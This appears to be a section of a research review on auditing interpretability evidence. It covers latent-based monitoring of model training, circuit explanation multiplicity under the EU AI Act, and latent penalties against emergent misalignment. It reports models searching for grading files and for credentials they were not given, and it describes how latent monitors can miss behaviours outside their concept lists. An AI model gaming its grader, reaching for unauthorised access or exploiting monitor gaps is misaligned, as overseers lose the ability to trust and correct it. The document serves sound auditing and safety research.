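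Wang, Dupré la Tour and their co-authors make the same point about their own success, since they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had a reliable way to grade it, and studied a model whose fine-tuning was brief. But they also repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that revealed the misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent and three related ones still ranked in the top 100, so an auditor might have noticed them by reading the labels.

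A latent can also give an early warning before behavioural tests show a problem, but researchers have to find the latent first. For example, the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

### Filtered features in developers' own reports

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the use of several filters. To monitor the model's training, Anthropic's researchers listed concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and found latents for each. They flagged a transcript if one of these latents was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Software built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting groups, and people read the most worrying ones.

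This process uncovered real problems. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched for files that would show how its task was graded. The researchers also added new concepts as they found them. Still, nobody would see a transcript whose only warning sign was a latent outside the list. If the dictionary splits a concept across many latents, each might also stay below the threshold.

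For other analyses, Anthropic's researchers chose latents by gradient attribution or because their labels looked relevant. They struggled to find a clear correlation between how strongly a latent could steer the model and how much its activation changed during post-training. This supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's doubts about ranking latents by activation difference after long and varied training.

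They also found that steering the same latent could have opposite effects at different strengths. In one episode, the model searched for credentials it had not been given, and a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening this latent made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model identified the danger and refused. In other settings, moderate steering made bad behaviour more common and stronger steering made it less common. An auditor who steered at a single strength could get the sign of the effect wrong, or find no effect and drop the latent.

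Anthropic describes that episode with suitable care. Its researchers report signs that the model represented its actions as risky, but no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong. They do not conclude that the model didn't know, which a filtered set of latents could not have shown.

Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, cites interpretability analyses as evidence that the model is aware of crossing a line when it acts recklessly. Missing latents are less of a problem for such a claim because it rests on the latents the researchers found. It depends more on whether they labelled those latents correctly.

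### Whether two analysts would file the same explanation

An audit is more credible if a second auditor would reach the same conclusion. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity* by turning circuits into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

In the consolidated text that Mahale quotes, Annex IV of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". They must also assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. None of this wording mentions circuits, so a circuit is only one possible way to meet the requirements.

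Mahale used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices an analyst must make: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt template and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. He set his hypotheses and thresholds before running the combinations.

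A simple program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the threshold. Of these, 41.1% led to the most common statement, "early layers, distributed", and 28.5% led to "late layers, sparse". Two analysts could therefore both follow published practice and reach contradictory conclusions.

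The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of combinations that produced a circuit, and n_c is the number that led to statement c. The result was 73.2%. Mahale calls a statement filable at a tolerance α if the most common version has a share of at least 1 − α. Even at a loose tolerance of 20%, that share would have to be at least 80%, almost twice what he found.

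Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections.

| What Mahale compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Layers and size | 73.2% |
| Layers and size, with every analyst using the same metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, among circuits of the same size | 27.1% |

The choice of metric mattered more than any of the other six choices, but agreeing on a metric would not solve the problem. The 27.1% in the last row is mostly an average of two extremes, because about 89% of the same-size pairs consist of two circuits with 10 connections or two with 10,000. Adding the size category to the statement hardly changed the overall figure. With it included, the 10-connection circuits disagreed in 45% of pairs and the 10,000-connection circuits never did. The agreement among the largest circuits is not very informative,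 because even random circuits with 1,000 connections or more touched every head and MLP layer in the model, so they all led to the same statement.

The discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size, so the searches did find something real.

Mahale also tested the view, which Bayat Makou and colleagues support, that different circuits can be versions of one mechanism. For each pair of circuits, he checked whether they were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

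kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The result was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest circuits, a third of the total, chose the right name only about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Unrelated errors from circuits that can't do the task don't show whether working circuits share a mechanism. The more relevant result is that kappa also stayed below 0.05 for circuits with about 95% accuracy. But those circuits differed only on the few prompts they got wrong, and they could make different errors while using the same main mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues also studied another task and varied the words in the prompts instead of the analyst's settings, so both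 results could be right.

The guessing circuits also raise doubts about the 73.2%. Each setting may be defensible, but a competent analyst would not file an explanation based on a circuit that can't do the task. Almost every circuit passed one of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, which produced 52% of the statements. It measures the damage from removing a circuit, so a circuit with a few essential connections can pass even if it can't do anything alone. An analyst who also required good performance would reject many of these circuits and might see less disagreement. Mahale notes that the range could also be wider than he measured, because the software lacks some published types of ablation.

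The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when he published. For now, the exact percentages matter less than the finding that ordinary choices can move the explanation from early layers to late ones.

Passing Mahale's test would not show that an explanation is complete either. All his search objectives score connections using gradients, so every analyst's circuit could leave out the same components.

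### Proposals for auditing interpretability research

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to develop shared standards for checking this kind of evidence. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that each explanation was partly right and that the studies' methods had made the two impossible to compare.

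They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Auditors would also trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it, which would be especially useful for filtered lists. Someone who traced the claim "these heads perform the task" would find a step where the researcher had discarded most of the model without testing it.

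Some of the guidelines that Lan and colleagues suggest address omissions directly. For patching, they recommend using several sets of prompts. For sparse autoencoders, they recommend checking how many examples of a concept activate the latent named after it, since a different latent may activate on some of them instead. They don't want these guidelines to become a checklist that makes a study look rigorous. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

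### What each claim requires

Many disputes about filtered lists would be easier to settle if researchers separated the claims they make from them.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This latent can cause the behaviour | Steering with it in a model that does not normally behave that way |
| This latent contributes to the behaviour | Removing or patching it on new prompts, compared with random latents |
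| These latents account for most of the behaviour | Removing all of them together and measuring the share of the effect that disappears |
| Nothing else contributes | Tests of the excluded components, alone and in combination |
| Removing these latents removes the behaviour | Removing them, then testing other prompts and repeating the tests after any further training |

A verified list supports claims about the latents on it, but not the claim that nothing else contributes, because the researcher tested only the latents that passed the filter. Nobody can test every combination of latents in a large model, so an auditor can at most justify a limit on the number or size of the omissions.

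The claim that removing some latents removes a behaviour can also later become false. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one, and chose 20. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice, with a penalty for moving those latents in the harmful direction.

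After one pass through the training data, misalignment was 40% without the penalty and 2.8% with a strong one, although the strong penalty made 12% of answers incoherent. With the later layers also frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence. Penalising random latents, or the ones whose activation had shifted most, worked less well or not at all. This is good evidence that the 20 latents contribute to misalignment and that selecting them carefully helped.

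With more passes through the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search and found other latents in the same layer that could now steer the model. Penalizing these too kept misalignment lower. When they replaced the layer's whole activation with the original model's while the model wrote its answers, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, in directions that the 20 latents did not cover.

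The new latents may not have mattered in the first model. Further training under the penalty favoured other routes to the behaviour, so the original list could have been nearly complete at the time. An auditor who says that a developer has removed a behaviour should therefore specify which version of the model they mean, and someone should repeat the search after more training.

### What an audit report should disclose

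Readers can judge a filtered list only if they know how the auditor made it. An audit report should give at least the following:

- the number and type of components scored, the layers they came from, and whether the autoencoder's error term was one of them
- the score, the prompts behind it, how the auditor averaged it, and whether the ranking used or ignored its sign
- the cut-off, the reason for it, and whether strong components were still appearing just above it
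- the number of components tested and the number that failed
- the effect of removing the whole list at once, as well as the individual effects
- the results of patching a random sample below the cut-off
- any other rankings or settings tried, and whether they would have changed the conclusion

A claim about how much of an effect a list covers needs a clear denominator. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of prompts. Removing 30 verified latents together lowers this to 12%, and replacing the layer's whole activation with that of a well-behaved model lowers it to 1%. The latents then cover (20 − 12) / (20 − 1) = 42% of the effect that passes through the layer. The auditor can call them important contributors, but more than half of that effect remains unexplained.

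An audit that finds nothing needs a different figure: how often the same procedure detects behaviours that researchers have planted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit detects such behaviours 35.5% of the time, the rate for ordinary chat in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. If it never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

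(0.10 × 0.645) / (0.10 × 0.645 + 0.90) = 6.7%

The audit lowered the risk from 10% to 6.7%. The best tool, with its 58.0% detection rate, would have lowered it to 4.5%. Both calculations assume that a real hidden behaviour would be as easy to find as a planted one.
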